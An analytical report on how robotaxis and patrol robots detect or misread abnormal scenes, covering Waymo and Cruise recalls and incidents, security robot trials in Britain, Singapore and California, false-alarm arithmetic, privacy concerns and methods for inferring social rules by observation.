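Koopman estimates that Waymo was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at obeying the school-bus law. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it is weak evidence until Waymo or NHTSA publishes the number of encounters with stopped buses. His argument about software versions is stronger. If the violations were new in the autumn of 2025, different software drove the earlier safe miles, so those miles did not predict how the new version would behave around buses. Waymo confirmed in its recall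 report that the behaviour appeared with the August release. A single update can therefore reduce the value of safety evidence collected over many years, and it reaches the whole fleet within weeks.

Koopman also criticizes Waymo for refusing the district's request to suspend service around school hours. He notes that its alternatives included putting safety drivers in the cars or using online bus-tracking data to avoid school buses. Waymo relied on its software updates, although Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reports that the district was recording an average of 1.5 violations a week.

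A reader of Koopman's article objected that driverless cars may be less safe in a few rare situations but much safer overall, and so could still save many lives. The reader added that most human drivers commit several traffic violations every day. This is a good argument against banning the cars, but the district had asked for much less. Waymo could have stopped driving in one city for a few hours on school days and kept nearly all of the safety benefit it claims. Some of its passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead, at a somewhat higher risk of a crash. That added risk should be counted, but it would have been small, and temporary if the fix worked.

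Koopman suggests that states give automated drivers something like the penalty points on a human licence, so that repeated dangerous violations would force a company to suspend service or avoid the situations its cars handle badly. But one piece of software drives thousands of cars, so it would collect points faster than any person even if it drove better. A fair system would have to count violations per encounter, which again requires figures that Waymo has not released.

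## Robotaxis that missed or misread an abnormal scene

A car can ask for help only after its software has detected that something is wrong, as it had in Austin and San Francisco. In November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes in California, and another tried to get past police officers who were holding back traffic. The cars in the closed lanes had probably missed the anomaly. In October 2023, a taxi run by Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, detected that it had been in a collision but misjudged what kind, and pulled over with a woman trapped underneath.

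Missed and misdiagnosed anomalies need different remedies. A car that misses an anomaly neither asks a human for help nor starts a fallback, so it needs better detection or a warning from someone outside the car. If the car misdiagnoses the anomaly, it responds to the wrong problem, which is why a more sensitive detector would not have helped Cruise. The school-bus fault that Waymo reported to NHTSA in 2025 was also a misdiagnosis, because the cars stopped correctly but then treated the bus as a vehicle waiting for them to get out of its way.

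### Closed lanes in Phoenix and the Bay Area

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists 13 times its cars entered freeway construction zones. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off the next lane.

Waymo says the May entries happened because its software failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Only the first fault is a missed anomaly. With the second, a car might detect the cones correctly and still drive between them to avoid a hazard it rated as worse.

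The entries came in clusters, probably because all the cars ran much the same software, so if one car misread a scene, the next was likely to misread it too. A single entry is therefore more informative than a single mistake by a human driver. If someone at the company noticed it in time, they could keep the rest of the fleet away. Waymo does not give the times of the entries, so it is unclear whether a warning could have reached the later cars.

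Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo updated the software on the 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and to let remote assistants do more once a car had entered one. Advance information is a good remedy for missed anomalies because it does not depend on the car's cameras detecting them. But it covers only reported closures, and it can become outdated when road crews move their cones.

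Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, according to its filing. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, reports that Waymo returned to freeways in California and Arizona in late July and early August.

The entries soon started again, with eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, Rivers reports. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to its later recall filing, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The three cars that entered a coned-off closure on 9 November are almost certainly the three that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says drove into active roadworks on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

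Eight entries in 37 days is about one every four or five days. We can't calculate the cars' recall, the share of closures they recognised, without knowing how many closures they met. They may have missed one in ten or one in ten thousand. The number of entries still matters because Waymo plans to grow from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months, according to *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026). At the same rate per car, there would then be about one entry a day.

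In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written after the June recall, Koopman criticized how Waymo had handled problems with school buses, flooded roads and construction zones. In each case, he wrote, the company tried a quick fix, saw more incidents and eventually issued a recall. He argued that a company that put safety first would have started investigating on 11 April and restricted its cars without waiting for more incidents. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing the Phoenix entries on 20 April, nine days after the first and one day after the next five.

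One odd event is often a fluke, and a company that stopped service after every fluke would hardly operate. This is a weaker defence for Waymo, whose cars share software, than for a taxi firm with thousands of different drivers. The committee restricted freeway driving after the April entries until the company had made operational changes, and the seven entries in May followed. The events of October and November, which happened after Koopman wrote, support his main complaint that Waymo returned to the freeway before showing that its fixes worked.

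### The traffic break on Interstate 280

A traffic break is a moving roadblock in which one or more police cars join the freeway, switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The traffic behind them slows or stops, leaving an empty stretch ahead where officers can remove debris or deal with a crash.

California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on northbound Interstate 280 to clear debris. A driverless Waymo came up to the stopped line and tried to get round it. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the car edged towards a gap near the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved into the gap, and the Waymo eventually moved back into line. Rivers adds that it had briefly driven onto the shoulder. Potter dates the encounter to Friday 6 November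 and Maxwell to Tuesday 10 November. The later date fits better with Rivers' account, which places the encounter a day after the three cars entered the roadworks.

The posted rules were little help because the speed limit and lane markings on that stretch had not changed, and no sign required drivers to stay behind the patrol cars. Drivers must obey the police, but the officers gave this order by the way they drove, so the software had to infer from a weaving car that it must not pass.

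Training on ordinary traffic data could even lead a car to pass the police during a traffic break. Traffic breaks are rare, so the data would contain few of them, but it would contain many examples of drivers going round an obstruction when there was space beside it, and of drivers getting clear of an erratic car. A detector might give the scene a high anomaly score, but the car could not tell from the score alone that the weaving was deliberate and that it should stay back. Hogan recalls being confused by his first traffic break after moving to California, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police because he could guess what an officer swerving with lights on wanted.

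Waymo has not explained how its software interpreted the scene. It may have missed the anomaly by failing to recognise the patrol cars as police, or misdiagnosed it by recognising them but taking them for an obstruction. Barmann wonders whether a Waymo can recognise police cars only when their lights are flashing. According to the filing to NHTSA, the June update improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. Police clearing debris from an otherwise ordinary freeway might not meet that condition.

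Copying other drivers would have been right on the freeway, where they had stopped, but wrong in Austin, where drivers passed the school bus. A robotaxi could handle both cases by giving more weight to other drivers when they hold back than when they go ahead. Waiting needlessly behind a stopped line usually loses only a little time, whereas following others into danger may hurt someone. This rule would also make some cars wait behind parked lorries, so it works best as a reason to look again or ask for help.

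### California's restriction and Waymo's recalls

The DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing its autonomous vehicles on the state's freeways from 11 November. In KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman says that the cars repeatedly entered active roadworks where people and equipment were present, posing "an imminent hazard to public safety". The traffic break also contributed to the decision. Groveman stresses that the new incidents came after restrictions and corrective measures that followed the 18 May entries.

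The restriction lasts until Waymo shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action. A software update is poor evidence of that, given what happened after the previous updates. Better evidence would be a count of the closures the cars meet and how many they enter. If they met 300 separate closures and entered none, Waymo could conclude with 95% confidence that they enter fewer than one in 100. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 would require about 3,000 closures. Waymo could reach that number faster by testing with safety drivers on board or in simulation, though simulated closures are weaker evidence.

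FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo linked the stoppage to "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101. The company suspended freeway driving in other states about a week after the California order took effect. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet.

One Waymo recall concerns closed freeway lanes. At the end of November, the company was still developing a fix and had taken its cars off freeways. Passengers in San Francisco therefore cannot take a Waymo to the airport for now. Waymo describes the recalls as standard steps in refining its technology as it expands into more complex driving environments.

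Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane events, but 11 events are too few to show that entering a closure is fairly safe. If one entry in five led to a collision, 11 entries would still pass without one about 9% of the time. The possible harm is also severe, because people in a closed lane may be on foot and do not expect a car to come through at speed. The DMV's restriction seems proportionate to that risk, because it removed the cars from the roads where they had repeatedly failed and left them running in the city.

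The other recall, over police hand signals, shows how a car can detect an abnormal situation and then lose track of it. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer directing traffic until something temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The car apparently stopped treating the order as valid once it could no longer detect the officer. A human driver would assume that the officer was still there. Waymo had already finished updating the fleet for this fault on 6 November.

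### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then drove forward about 20 feet, reaching roughly 7 mph, and dragged her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

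Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the car had detected the collision but classified it as a side impact. The software's response depended on the type of collision, and in this case it was to pull over out of traffic. If the car had recognised that it had hit a person in front of it, it should have stayed where it was.

The woman was low on the ground, where the software tracked people badly. A camera on the side of the car captured her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs while the car was first coming to a halt, but it did not classify them as part of a person or continue to track them. The part of the software that chose what to do next therefore could not use what the camera had captured. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had happened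 and would not have driven on without checking.

Pulling over is a sensible default after a minor collision. A car left in a traffic lane may cause another crash or block an ambulance, and the kerb is usually a better place for passengers to get out. Reaching a minimal risk condition therefore often involves driving further. But this is safe only if the car has correctly determined that nobody is underneath it or in its way.

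How reliable that diagnosis must be depends on the expected harm from moving and from staying. Suppose, as an invented example, that moving with a person under the car would do 1,000 times the harm expected from staying in the lane. The car should then pull over only if the probability that someone is there is below one in 1,000. A classifier that picks the most likely type of collision and treats it as certain ignores that probability. It could be right 99 times out of 100 and still not be reliable enough to justify moving.

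As in Austin, the car had already stopped, so it could have waited a few seconds for a remote assistant to look through its cameras. Waiting in a city street at night would probably have done little harm.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would remain stationary after a collision of this type. Cruise estimated in the recall filing that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving two million miles a week, as Waymo's was in 2025, would have one every five to fifty weeks. Such collisions are too rare for ordinary test driving to reveal reliably, so engineers would have to anticipate them or choose a response that remains safe when the car's diagnosis is wrong.

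Cruise's cars did not return to driverless service in California. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits later in October, citing the danger to the public and accusing Cruise of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. The suspension covered both testing and carrying the public, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Waymo's restriction in 2026 was much narrower. Rules that California adopted that year let the DMV limit a company's locations, speeds, fleet size or driving in bad weather, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

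### Whether stopping is always safe

Companies have good reasons to make stopping the usual fallback. A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so slowing from 40 to 20 mph removes three quarters of it. A stationary car cannot run into anyone, and a remote worker has time to look at the scene and advise. Most importantly, stopping requires less understanding of the situation than any other manoeuvre, which helps when the software detects a situation it cannot interpret. Aurora and Waymo both told Senator Markey that they use fallbacks of this kind.

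On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road that it could not safely cross. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes the resulting recall, which covered cars that might detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. The software had correctly detected the flooding, but it should have stopped the car before the water.

On an open freeway, however, a sudden stop is also dangerous. A driver following at 65 mph who reacts in a second and a half and brakes hard on a dry road needs more than 100 metres to stop. If the halted car is just beyond a bend or behind a lorry, the driver may not have that distance. The danger is much smaller behind a traffic break, because everyone is slowing down together. The choice is harder for a car that has already entered a closed lane, because it may be in the way of a construction vehicle if it stops and may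 hit a worker if it continues. It may be best for the car to creep to a clear spot under human guidance, which is presumably why Waymo gave its remote assistants more ability to help in construction zones.

In July 2026, the US regulator complained that driverless cars were entering emergency scenes and freezing there. Such a car fails to recognise the scene early enough to stay out, then stops where firefighters or ambulance crews need to work once it finds the situation abnormal. The same stop would have been fine 50 metres earlier. A company that measured only how often its cars stopped after an alarm might count such a stop as a success.

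California's rules now cover getting robotaxis out of an area as well as stopping them. Maxwell reports that since 1 July 2026, companies have had to staff an emergency line that lets first responders reach a remote operator within 30 seconds. Local officials can also order a company to clear its cars from an area within two minutes, and police can issue a notice to the company when a car breaks a traffic law or enters an active emergency scene.

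These measures suit a fire in a city street better than a traffic break, because a car at 65 mph covers more than half a mile in 30 seconds and more than two miles in two minutes. The officers on Interstate 280 had no contact with Waymo and used their patrol cars to block the taxi. The two-minute order also helps only if the cars can follow it. If a car has stopped because its software cannot interpret the scene, a person has to find it a way out or come and drive it.

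## Patrol robots that watch for unusual or forbidden conduct

A patrol robot's job is to find anomalies, which are often people, whereas a robotaxi looks for them so that it can drive safely. In a British office, a robot from the STRANDS research project learned how people usually moved, and it responded when someone moved differently. In Singapore, robots called Xavier looked for five kinds of offence that government agencies had chosen in advance.

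### An office robot that learned the routine

*The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) describes four deployments in which robots worked for a combined 104 days and drove 116 km. Two were in a care home for elderly people in Vienna, where the robot guided visitors, displayed the day's menu and news, and accompanied walking therapy. The other two were with the security firm G4S, whose robot, Bob, patrolled an office in Tewkesbury, England. The G4S deployments account for 56 of the days and 65 of the kilometres. The longest unbroken run ended after 28 days, when the robot's motors stopped responding to commands.

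Bob modelled the three-dimensional structure of the rooms, the objects in them and the people, and tracked how each changed over time. It also checked whether anyone had left a fire exit open. In the first trial, in 2014, it also checked that desks were clear of paper, according to the University of Birmingham, which led the project. These checks apply documented norms, because a fire exit should be shut however often people prop it open, whereas Bob judged how people walked against an observed norm.

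In the 2015 office deployment, the robot detected 42,850 walking paths. Its software described each path in relation to landmarks, such as approaching or leaving a desk, and ignored small differences in position. Every night it grouped a selection of the day's paths into clusters of similar ones. By day, if someone's path was far enough from the centre of every cluster, the robot drove up and asked them to confirm their identity with a card reader.

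Asking for a card is a mild response, which suits such weak evidence. A visitor, a new employee or someone on crutches may walk in an unusual way. A thief who goes straight to a desk and leaves, however, would match common clusters of paths. Hawes and colleagues do not report how many people Bob approached or how many of them had no right to be there. The robot detected about 1,200 paths a day. If it had checked them all with a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would have stopped about 12 innocent people daily.

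To reach people before they walked off, Bob had to match a path to a cluster using only the start of the path. Hawes and colleagues tested this on the first 20% of each path, which may be as little as half a metre, since the average path was only 2.44 metres long. Trained on the first week's data, the software found 24% of the paths that belonged to a given cluster, and 72% of its matches were right. With five weeks of data, it found 48% of the paths, but only 63% of its matches were right.

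The robots also asked people for help with their own failures. When something pressed a robot's bumper, a cut-off stopped it driving, and it asked anyone nearby to push it clear, repeating the request until it recovered. In the 2015 deployments, 177 of 325 such recoveries succeeded. A recovery counted as successful if no other failure followed within a minute or a metre of travel.

### A separate expectation for each hour

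An office may be busy at noon and empty at midnight. A detector with one expectation for the whole day would either raise alarms every morning or miss a midnight visitor. STRANDS researchers at the University of Lincoln developed frequency map enhancement, which calculates a separate probability for each moment from the cycles in past observations. Krajník, Pulido Fentanes and colleagues, in *Frequency Map Enhancement*, write the probability that, say, a door is open at time t as

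p(t) = p₀ + Σ pⱼ cos(ωⱼt + φⱼ).

Here p₀ is the long-run average. Each cosine is a regular wave, where ωⱼ sets how often it repeats, pⱼ how strong it is and φⱼ when it peaks. The software uses a Fourier transform to split a record of observations into these waves, then keeps only the strongest few.

Suppose a door is open half the time overall, and the strongest wave repeats every 24 hours, peaks at noon and has a strength of 0.45. With t in hours after midnight, the probability that the door is open is

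p(t) = 0.5 + 0.45 cos(2π(t − 12)/24).

Let the alarm sound when the door is in a state that had a probability below 10%.

| Time | Probability that the door is open | Alarm if open | Alarm if shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight | 0.05 | Yes | No |
| 6 a.m. | 0.50 | No | No |
| 9 a.m. | 0.82 | No | No |
| Noon | 0.95 | No | Yes |
| 9 p.m. | 0.18 | No | No |

An open door raises an alarm only between about 10:10 p.m. and 1:50 a.m., and a closed door only between about 10:10 a.m. and 1:50 p.m. At other times, neither state is surprising enough to trigger an alarm.

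It takes several waves together to represent weekends. A single wave that repeats every seven days raises or lowers the probability of an open door by nearly the same amount at every hour of a given day. It therefore cannot make an open door unlikely at noon on Sunday without also changing the probability for Sunday night.

But adding waves eventually makes the predictions worse. In an earlier paper, *Spectral Analysis for Long-Term Robotic Mapping*, Krajník, Pulido Fentanes and colleagues pointed a robot's sensors at an office door for a week and collected 18 million readings. A model with 15 waves reproduced 95% of that week, but models with two or three were better at predicting days in the following week, because the extra waves had fitted one-off events in the first.

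In another experiment, a robot visited three places in a laboratory every five minutes and checked for people. At a 90% confidence level, the detector flagged someone entering at night and a sudden absence of people just before and after a meeting. It classed someone's presence on Monday morning as normal at one place and as an anomaly at the other two. The anomaly score doesn't distinguish a burglar who comes in at night from a student who is there to meet a deadline.

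This was a demonstration on past data. Krajník and colleagues fitted the model to the whole week, including the events the model then flagged, and did not count false alarms. The data included only one Monday, so the model could not have separated a Monday habit from something that happened once.

In a deployment of more than ten weeks, a robot learned that people kept a laboratory safety door closed at night. It used this to plan its work for weekday afternoons, when a closed door was least likely to cut it off from its charger. The robot's model recorded only what usually happened to the door. If staff had propped the door open every night, the model would have classed that as normal, and the robot might have raised an alarm when someone shut it.

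### Xavier's list of offences

On 5 September 2021, Singapore's Home Team Science and Technology Agency (HTX), which develops technology for public safety, began a three-week trial in Toa Payoh Central, a busy town centre. Four other public agencies took part. HTX (2021) listed the "undesirable social behaviours" that Xavier would detect:

- smoking in prohibited areas
- illegal hawking, or street selling
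- improperly parked bicycles within HDB Hub, a complex that includes a shopping mall
- gatherings of more than five people, which broke the pandemic rules of the time
- motorised mobility devices and motorcycles on footpaths

When Xavier detected one of these behaviours, it alerted a control centre and displayed a suitable message to the public. Officers at the centre could watch its video, speak through an intercom, play a recorded message or send someone. In Popular Science's *Singapore’s new robot cops will focus on small-time crime*, HTX's Rachel Tan says Xavier "has no enforcement authority". The government also said it was not using the robots to identify or act against offenders during the trial, according to CBS News' *Singapore trials patrol robots to warn people of "undesirable" behavior*.

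The authorities specified the offences, but HTX's engineers still had to train software to recognise each one. HTX's *Meet our newest patrol pal, Xavier!* (2021) explains that they built a separate detector for each agency. They had little real footage of the rarer offences, so they collected video at the site from the height of the robot's cameras and added public datasets and computer-generated images. To recognise a smoker, the software looked for the person's posture and the outline of a cigarette in the mouth, according to The Star's *Autonomous robots to weed out ‘undesirable social behaviours’ in Singapore* (2021). Someone chewing a pen might look similar. A system that only counts people close together would also wrongly flag six strangers waiting for a lift as a gathering.

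On one patrol, a Xavier robot stopped in front of some elderly residents watching a chess match. It pointed a camera at them and played a message: "Please keep one-meter distancing, please keep to five persons per group." CBS News does not make clear whether the software or an officer triggered the recording. Either way, the robot corrected the residents in public and could not discuss the correction with them unless an officer joined in through the intercom.

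Singapore's later patrol robots have mostly had other duties. In January 2022, HTX was testing a dashboard in Toa Payoh from which one person could send orders to several types of robot, according to The Star's *Dashboard to control all Home Team robots on trial at Toa Payoh* (2022). In June 2023, the Singapore Police Force's *Operationalisation Of Patrol Robots At Changi Airport Terminal 4* (2023) announced that robots had been patrolling the terminal since April. These robots give officers a view of an incident and can warn bystanders or enforce a cordon. The announcement mentions neither Xavier nor its list of offences. The Star's *Police robots to be deployed across Singapore* (2023) reports that the police planned to use more patrol robots across the country after over five years of trials and small deployments. In July 2025, HTX began testing Gibson, a patrol robot that officers can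 also ride, according to Ngo's *Singapore deploys police robots at Changi Airport for patrolling and ride-hailing* (2025).

### What a routine and a list each miss

A robot that has learned a place's usual routine will flag harmless novelty, such as the first evening of a chess tournament. A robot that checks for a list of forbidden acts won't flag the tournament unless it breaks a listed rule, but it also won't flag someone who has collapsed on the pavement, because collapsing is not an offence. The routine-based robot might flag that person, since people rarely lie there.

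Fixed rules and learned routines also become outdated in different ways. The five-person limit was a temporary pandemic measure, and someone had to remove it from the software once the rule changed. A learned routine can update itself, but it will then pick up bad habits too.

People who monitor robots can get used to repeated problems and stop reporting them. Delshad Sisi and Linke (2025), in *Evaluation of Mobile Robot Teams for Security of Caltrans Equipment Yards*, studied two robot dogs that patrolled a yard in San Bernardino, California, for six months in 2024. The yard belongs to Caltrans, the state transport department, which has lost millions of dollars' worth of catalytic converters to thieves. Employees of the supplier, Asylon, drove the robots remotely and judged what was suspicious. After three months, the researchers found that Asylon had stopped contacting the yard about repeated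 problems, such as gates that staff kept leaving unlocked. The written procedure required a report every time, and the unlocked gates still gave thieves a way in.

On 22 August, the researchers staged a break-in to test Asylon's response. A yard attendant was to play the intruder from 9 p.m., but the operators skipped that patrol, and he waited more than 45 minutes for a robot. When one arrived, he opened and closed toolboxes in the back of a truck. The operator followed him for about ten minutes and noted that he wore a badge, did not hide and shut the toolboxes. Asylon concluded that he was an employee and sent an e-mail instead of calling the police.

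Asylon was right, because the man was an employee, and he had given the operator good reasons to think so. But a thief can buy a badge holder, and Delshad Sisi and Linke decided that operators' own judgement was too subjective. They changed the procedure so that operators would treat anyone suspicious in the yard after 8 p.m. as an intruder and call the police at once. This should catch more thieves, but operators will also call the police on staff who work late.

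Over the six months, Asylon recorded 34 security events in about 3,350 patrols. The events included 13 unsecured gates, ten cases of damaged fencing and three suspicious people, none of whom was an intruder. One was the attendant, another was an employee who had arrived early, and the third was a passer-by outside the fence who stared at the robot and walked away.

There were no thefts during the trial, compared with four confirmed incidents of theft or vandalism in the previous five months. Delshad Sisi and Linke suggest that the sight of the robots may have deterred thieves. That is plausible, but six months at one yard is too little evidence to be sure. The robots would have been less useful against a thief who watched their schedule, because on an average weeknight there were about three hours in total when neither was on patrol.

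Operators can learn a site's routine as well. According to ASIS International, the team at a warehouse run by the logistics company GXO, which uses the same model of robot, gradually learned what looked suspicious there. For example, they learned to look for access hatches with missing covers, which endanger workers but might not appear on a list of security threats.

### False-alarm figures

HTX gave no false-alarm rate in its announcements of the Xavier trial, and Hawes and colleagues gave none for Bob's alerts. Some recent research reports success rates, which are hard to convert into false-alarm rates.

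*Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes a patrol robot that detects and explains anomalies, then makes a phone call, sends an e-mail or sounds a siren. The robot was right in 114 of 125 trials. The paper calls this a precision of 91.2%, but it is the accuracy, the share of all trials with a correct answer. It doesn't show how many of the 11 errors were false alarms and how many were missed anomalies.

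*SafeGuard ASF* (2026) tested a humanoid robot for industrial sites. In the intruder scenario, it reports complete success in 88% of trials, partial success in 10% and failure in 2%. Partial success means the robot detected the problem but responded poorly, for example by sending a late alert. The paper lists 20 trials, which cannot be right because 88% of 20 is 17.6. The percentages would fit 50 trials. If every trial included an intruder, as the scenario's name suggests, the result measures how often the robot missed one, but not how often it would raise a false alarm when no intruder was present.

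The same problem affects an earlier US Army test of security robots from three companies, described in *DEVCOM ARL FY22 Industry Autonomy Technology Assessment (IATA) Final Report* (Childers, Millemaci and colleagues, 2022). All five planned runs among buildings included at least one person to detect, and the companies knew beforehand what would happen. Childers and colleagues concluded that the technology was ready for limited surveillance tasks. A guard company would also need to know how the robots perform over weeks when almost nothing happens.

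Suppose 10,000 people pass a patrol robot in a town centre, and 50 of them are smoking where it is forbidden. If the software detects 90% of the smokers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it raises 45 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. About two thirds of the people flagged would have done nothing wrong.

### Record, report, speak or block

When a patrol robot raises a false alarm about a person, much of the harm falls on someone who has done nothing wrong. The operator, who sets the alarm threshold, may hardly notice that harm.

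Recording takes none of the time of the person being watched, but someone may later misuse the record. Reporting to a human adds a check before anyone confronts the person. Reporting would usually be enough for most of the offences Xavier watched for, since a badly parked bicycle can wait a few minutes. G4S took a similar view of Bob, and its technology marketing head, David Ella, said that the robot would highlight abnormal situations for human officers and would not replace them.

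A robot that speaks to someone can end a minor offence immediately, without a fine, but it can also embarrass an innocent person in public. A general reminder that smoking is banned in the area is safer than an accusation, because it is true even if the software is wrong. Bob's request for a card is also reasonable, since the person can settle the matter in seconds.

A robot that has to come close before it speaks may arrive too late. In the *SafeGuard ASF* tests, driving or walking to the scene took 55% to 70% of the total response time, while the software took about a second to choose a response. A fixed camera with a loudspeaker would not have to travel.

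Blocking someone's way needs much better evidence, because it can cause a fall, provoke a fight or trap a person who is running from danger. The cordon robots at Changi are easier to defend because a cordon applies to everyone, an incident is already under way, and the robots hold people back with lights, sirens and loudspeakers until officers arrive.

People may welcome a robot that watches for trouble and still dislike being corrected by it. In *Embodied Hazard Mitigation*, 22 of 30 participants preferred the robot with anomaly detection and six were neutral. The paper reports this as a preference score of 83.3%, counting each neutral answer as half a vote in favour. Participants were judging a robot that detects hazards, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would react if it accused them of something. At the San Bernardino yard, only three staff answered the survey. One wanted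 more robot patrols, one did not and one was neutral.

A better test of Xavier would have compared how smokers responded to a message from the robot, a word from an officer and an ordinary sign. If the sign had worked as well as the robot, the town could have had the same benefit without a moving camera.

### Privacy and the case for robots

The agencies behind Xavier justified the robot mainly on staffing grounds. Lily Ling of the Singapore Food Agency said that watching for illegal hawkers requires many officers stationed across the island. Ong Ka Hing of HTX said that the workforce was shrinking and that robots could reduce the number of officers needed on foot patrol. The argument is serious in an ageing country, but its strength depends on the false-alarm rate. If officers must check two false alerts for every real one, some of the time they save on patrol goes into watching video.

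Critics objected to the added surveillance. The digital rights activist Lee Yi Ting told the news agency AFP that such devices add to people's sense that they must watch what they say and do. Indulekshmi Rajeswari, a privacy lawyer, said that privacy law places no limits on what the government can do. Critics already had a reason for concern because Singapore officials had admitted earlier that year that police had accessed data from the country's coronavirus contact-tracing system. The government later passed a law limiting its use.

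The two robots added little to the 90,000 police cameras Singapore already had, but they could move, detect particular conduct automatically and confront people on the spot. The government's assurance that it would not act against offenders covered only the trial. Calvin Ng of the Land Transport Authority said Xavier could help focus enforcement by reporting where reckless riders had been spotted. This is a sensible use of patrol data, but it means keeping information after the robot has moved on.

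A robot that learns routines may need to collect more personal data than one that checks for a fixed list of offences. Bob had to record the movements of people who were doing nothing unusual to learn which paths were normal. Software that looks for five offences can discard all other footage, although Xavier streamed all-round video to the control centre. To protect privacy, an operator could use a short list of offences, delete footage that matches none of them, and publish how often the alerts are wrong.

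## Experiments in inferring a group's rules by watching it

A patrol robot that learns how people usually walk through an office does not learn whether they have to walk that way. If everyone leaves by the left-hand door, the other door may be for emergencies only, or the left one may be nearer the car park. A system that confuses habits with rules raises false alarms when people break a habit, and copies violations that have become common.

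Norm identification means working out a group's rules by watching it. Researchers study it mostly in simulations of several robots or programs, known as agents, because they know the true rules there and can count the mistakes.

### Punishment, compliance and statements

A newcomer can learn from violations that somebody punishes, from people who comply, and from what people say about the rules.

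Punishment of a violation is the clearest behavioural evidence of a rule, because a habit does not explain why an attendant shouts at someone for using the wrong door. *Internal agent architecture for norm identification*, by Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, describes agents that infer the rule for using a park. Agents of this type look for sanctions, such as a shout or a fine, and learn which situations come before them. When nearly everyone obeys, they have few sanctions to learn from.

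Compliance is much more common, but it is ambiguous, since people may do the same thing without any rule.

A stated rule is clear, but it may express only the speaker's preference. *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (Ren, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated town of agents run by language models, a few of which campaigned for their own standards. In every run, all the agents eventually adopted some shared standards, and conflicts almost vanished. One agent, a habitual smoker, accepted a ban on smoking indoors and later reminded someone else of it. Norms about what people ought to do spread more easily than norms about what most people do. Before adopting a norm, an agent checked that it matched what the agent had heard or seen, was of the right type, and neither duplicated nor contradicted a norm it already held. These checks did not show whether anyone else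 accepted the norm.

### Plans that nobody follows

*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2013) infers rules from what people could have done but avoided. A newcomer using this method needs a plan library, which lists the ways to reach each goal, and a program that can work out someone's goal from their actions.

They give the example of a ban on passing through London on the way from Aberdeen to Paris. When the newcomer sees someone travel via Amsterdam, it infers that the goal is Paris and lists the other possible routes, including those through London and Dublin. Amsterdam becomes a possible obligation, and London and Dublin become possible prohibitions. If the next traveller goes via Dublin, the newcomer can rule out an obligation to pass through Amsterdam and a ban on Dublin. After many journeys, the remaining candidates are the places everyone passed through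 and the places everyone avoided.

A single journey through London permanently removes that prohibition, even if the traveller was breaking the rule. A second version of the method therefore counts the evidence for and against each rule, and keeps the rule if the ratio exceeds a threshold. If 18 travellers avoid London and two pass through it, the ratio is nine.

Counting does not help if people avoid London because it is expensive. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that differences in cost can lead the method to infer false rules, and that some apparent obligations may be informal conventions or the only available choice. In an unpublished test on a simulated road network, a simpler version of the method found the true rules when every driver complied. It also reported many false obligations when it had only a few journeys to learn from.

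### How the probability of a rule changes

A Bayesian method gives each possible rule a probability and updates it after every observation. The size of the change depends on how much more likely the observation would be if the rule existed than if it did not.

Suppose a hospital robot sees people walking round a marked patch of floor, and starts with a probability of 0.1 that a rule forbids crossing it. If the rule exists, people go round 95% of the time. If it does not, they go round 60% of the time anyway, because the patch is out of their way. The calculation is easiest in odds, which are the probability that the rule exists divided by the probability that it does not:

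new odds = old odds × P(observation if the rule exists) / P(observation if it does not).

The starting odds are 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Each person who goes round multiplies them by 0.95/0.6, or about 1.58. After ten people the odds are about 11, which is a probability of 0.92. If the next person walks straight across, this multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.4, or 0.125, and the probability falls to 0.58. About five more people would have to go round to make up for that violation.

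If 95% of people would go round even without a rule, each observation leaves the odds of a rule unchanged. The probability would still be 0.1 after the robot had watched a million people go round, because this kind of data cannot distinguish a rule from an equally strong habit.

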